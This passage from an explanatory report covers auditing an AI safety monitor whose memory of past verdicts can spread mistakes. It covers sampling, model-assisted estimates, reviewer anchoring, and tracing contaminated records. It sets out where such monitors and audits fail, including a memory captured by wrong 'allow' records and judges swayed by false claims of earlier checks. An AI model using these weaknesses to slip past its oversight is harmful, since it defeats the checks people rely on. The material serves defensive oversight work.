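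Concentrating checks on a small, risky group finds more mistakes but can make the estimate of the overall mistake rate less precise. A company that needs both to find mistakes and to measure how common they are should reserve part of its budget for each.

### Choosing records by doubt, disagreement or use

A company could also select the records about which the monitor was least sure, those on which a second model disagrees, or those that the monitor retrieves most often. Here is how many of the 49 wrong "allow" records each method would find in 300 checks, under assumptions chosen for illustration:

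| How the company picks 300 records | Wrong "allow" records found | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.5 | None |
| From the 500 the monitor was least sure of | 7 | Those 500 include 12 of the 49 |
| All those a second model would block, then others at random | 40 | The model would block 147 of the "allow" records, including 40 of the 49 |
| In proportion to how often the monitor retrieved them | 6 | It retrieved 12 of the 49 fifty times each and the rest three times each |

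An audit limited to doubtful records would, like a confidence filter, miss the mistakes the monitor was sure about. The error rate it found, 2.4% in this example, also couldn't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest of the memory.

The second model does best in the table only because it catches most of the monitor's mistakes. If the two models shared most of their mistakes, it might find ten mistakes instead of 40. The company would also learn little about the records the models agreed on. Even if 153 random checks of those records found no mistakes, up to about 2% of them, or roughly 190, could still be wrong.

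Checking by use finds only six wrong records, but they do the most damage. About five of them would come from the heavily used group of 12, and removing those would eliminate a third of the monitor's retrievals of a wrong "allow," compared with about 3% for a random audit of 300. Once reviewers find one wrong record, they can check its nearest neighbors, since copied mistakes cluster together. None of the audit studies discussed here has tested selection by use, so the case for it rests on calculations like this one.

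Gao and colleagues compared some of these rules for estimating an average rather than for finding mistakes. In their simulation, selecting items by the models' uncertainty did about as well as random selection, and selecting by disagreement did much worse. The best rule used earlier audits to learn which items had human answers that were hard to predict, and selected those items more often. It needed 10.4% fewer human labels than random selection to reach the same precision.

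As with Stripe's released payments, any such rule has to give every record some chance of selection so that the analyst can weight the results. *AURA* (2026) also learns which model judgments to check as human answers come in. It improved accuracy with far fewer checks than standard methods, but learning to tell good judgments from bad ones was harder with real human preferences than with simulated data.

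### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A second model can label all 9,800 "allow" records cheaply, though some of its labels will be wrong. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human audit to correct the total:

estimate = model's average over all records + average of (human label − model label) over the audited records

A violation counts as 1 and a harmless case as 0. The second model marks 147 of the 9,800 records as violations, or 1.5%. Suppose people audit 300 random records, of which the model marked four as violations, and find only one real violation. The correction is (1 − 4)/300, or −1.0%, which lowers the estimate from 1.5% to 0.5%, the true rate. The method doesn't require the model to be accurate, because the random audit measures the model's bias.

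An inaccurate model can still make the estimate less precise. In this example, the model mislabels 116 records (107 false alarms and nine misses), but only 49 records are violations. The correction therefore varies more from sample to sample than a simple count of violations would. Using the model's labels at full weight would more than double the number of human checks needed for the same precision. Later versions of the method adjust the weight to how useful the labels are. Here the best weight would be about 0.27, and the company would need roughly a fifth fewer human checks than without the model.

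Gao and colleagues report that a method that learns both the weights and which items to check needed fewer human labels on real data. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, it needed about 870 labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best rival method.

Another approach uses human labels to estimate a model judge's error rates, then corrects the judge's overall result. Its results are less encouraging. Choi and colleagues tested 56 combinations of a judge and a model being judged on text questions. Even under idealized conditions, only six needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit, and none did on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting its overall result this way would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

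High accuracy can be misleading because a judge that accepts almost everything will usually be right when most answers are correct. The problem is worse when the memory is full of "allow" records, since a judge that approved all 9,800 would be 99.5% accurate and find none of the violations. For a company with a small budget, a second model is therefore more useful for choosing which records people should check than for replacing human labels.

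### Reviewers who see the monitor's verdict first

An audit also depends on reviewers reaching their own conclusions. People tend to rely too much on automated advice, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and strongly shifted the labels they chose. Scoring the models against these assisted labels raised the models' measured performance. An audit that shows people the monitor's verdict could overstate the monitor's accuracy in the same way.

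Seeing an AI's findings can greatly change what human reviewers mark, even in detailed reviews. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), people looked for mistakes in AI-generated video ads. Reviewers who could see an AI judge's findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, compared with 26% for reviewers of the same ads who couldn't see them. One person reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

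It is unknown which reviewers were closer to the truth. Those who saw the judge's findings accepted 75% of the ones about products. They may have accepted too many, because in a separate set of scenes with blind labels, only 46% of those the judge flagged were defective. But the person who reviewed both ways seemed to lose concentration when working without the findings. The share of scenes this reviewer marked fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5.

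Blind review removes the monitor's influence but does not keep reviewers attentive. A sensible procedure is to have the reviewer judge the case from the policy and all the relevant facts, record an answer, and only then see the monitor's verdict. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that making people decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, then saw an AI's ratings, some with planted errors, and rarely changed their own. This protects against bad advice, but it also meant they seldom adopted good advice.

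To check whether reviewers are paying attention, a company can mix in cases with known answers. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted mistakes, they probably miss around 40% of real ones that are equally hard to spot, and the audit's estimate should allow for this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting mistakes in this way and comparing the monitor's known error rate with how often reviewers overrule it. If a monitor is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers overrule it 1% of the time, they catch at most a fifth of its mistakes.

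People's labels need checking too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used an automated evaluator to decide whether models' responses showed a successful jailbreak, and found 84 responses on which the evaluator disagreed with the human label. Reviewers judged these again without seeing either answer and sided with the evaluator on 18, including 16 of the 74 that the human had labeled a jailbreak and the evaluator had not. The review covered only disagreements, so it could not have found mistakes that the human and the evaluator shared.

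### Tracing what a wrong record influenced

When an audit finds a wrong record, correcting that record alone leaves the copies in place. If the system has noted which records were in the prompt for each verdict, it can follow the mistake forward:

1. Set the wrong record aside so that the search no longer returns it.
2. List the later verdicts whose prompts included it.
3. Decide those cases again, oldest first, without the wrong record and without showing the old verdict.
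4. Wherever the verdict changes, treat the old one as another wrong record and return to step 1. Where it stays the same, go no further along that path.
5. Have a person confirm the changed verdicts before the new labels enter the memory.

In the contractor example, the audit finds that Monday's "allow" was wrong. Thursday's prompt included that record, so the monitor decides the call center's request again without it and blocks the request. The following week's prompt included both wrong records, so the system sets them aside and reopens that case too. The company also has to deal with consequences that correcting the memory can't undo, such as emails already sent.

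Step 4 keeps the work manageable. When each case retrieves three records, each record appears in about three later prompts on average. Without Step 4, reviewers who followed every path could have to reopen 3 cases, then 9, then 27, even if most of the verdicts were sound. If nobody stored the prompts' contents, the only option left is a rollback by date, like NELL's.

Hiding the old verdict in step 3 is important because a false claim about an earlier check can change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself (*Grounded but Not Immune*, 2026). In the same paper, suppressing the influence of such claims also removed helpful corrections, so a general instruction to ignore earlier information has a drawback. Leaving out only the label under review avoids this problem.

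Using provenance to trace a mistake is different from using it to show the model a mark beside each record. Chen and colleagues tested such marks at different levels of accuracy. Contamination was lowest when the marks matched the truth and highest when they contradicted it. Random marks carried no information, yet contamination with them averaged 0.856, well above the midpoint of 0.664 between the two extremes, and it was closer to the worse extreme for all five models. In a further test with partly accurate marks, contamination did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

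A mark such as "checked against the agreement register" is therefore more useful than one that names only the writer, as long as someone actually did the check. The system can also use the mark to rank records, as in the tests that gave unvetted records less weight.

### Comparing verdicts with the memory on and off

An audit can also test the memory's effect by having the monitor judge the same case twice, once with retrieved records and once without. If the two verdicts differ, the memory probably changed the decision. The company should repeat a few prompts unchanged as a control, because a model's answers can vary on their own.

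Unlike agreement with past verdicts, this comparison can distinguish the two resting states of the worked example, where 13% and 87% of records are wrong. Suppose the monitor errs on 5% of cases with its memory off, and these errors are independent of those it makes with its memory on. The two verdicts would then differ on about 16% of cases when the memory is mostly correct and 84% when it is captured.

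The monitor's verdicts with and without the memory may differ often because the memory supplies company practices that the policy leaves out. A high rate of differences therefore doesn't prove there is a problem, and people have to decide which verdict is right. Because the monitor chooses between "allow" and "block," exactly one of two differing verdicts is correct. When the verdicts agree, the memory didn't change the outcome, so reviewers only need to judge the differences to measure the memory's overall effect.

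The company should break down the audit results by type of case, because a good average can hide frequent errors on one subject. Suppose the monitor judges 1,000 cases with and without its memory, and the verdicts differ on 60. Blind reviewers find that the verdicts made with memory were right in 42 of these cases and wrong in 18, so the memory prevented 24 more mistakes than it caused. But if ten of the 60 cases involved customer files and the memory led to the wrong verdict in nine of those, it needs repair on that subject.

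The comparison roughly doubles the number of model calls for the cases it covers, so a company might run it on a random tenth of its traffic and on every type of case that has recently caused trouble. The comparison would not reveal Monday's mistake, because the monitor would probably make the same mistake with the memory off. The human audit should therefore also include some cases on which the two verdicts agree.
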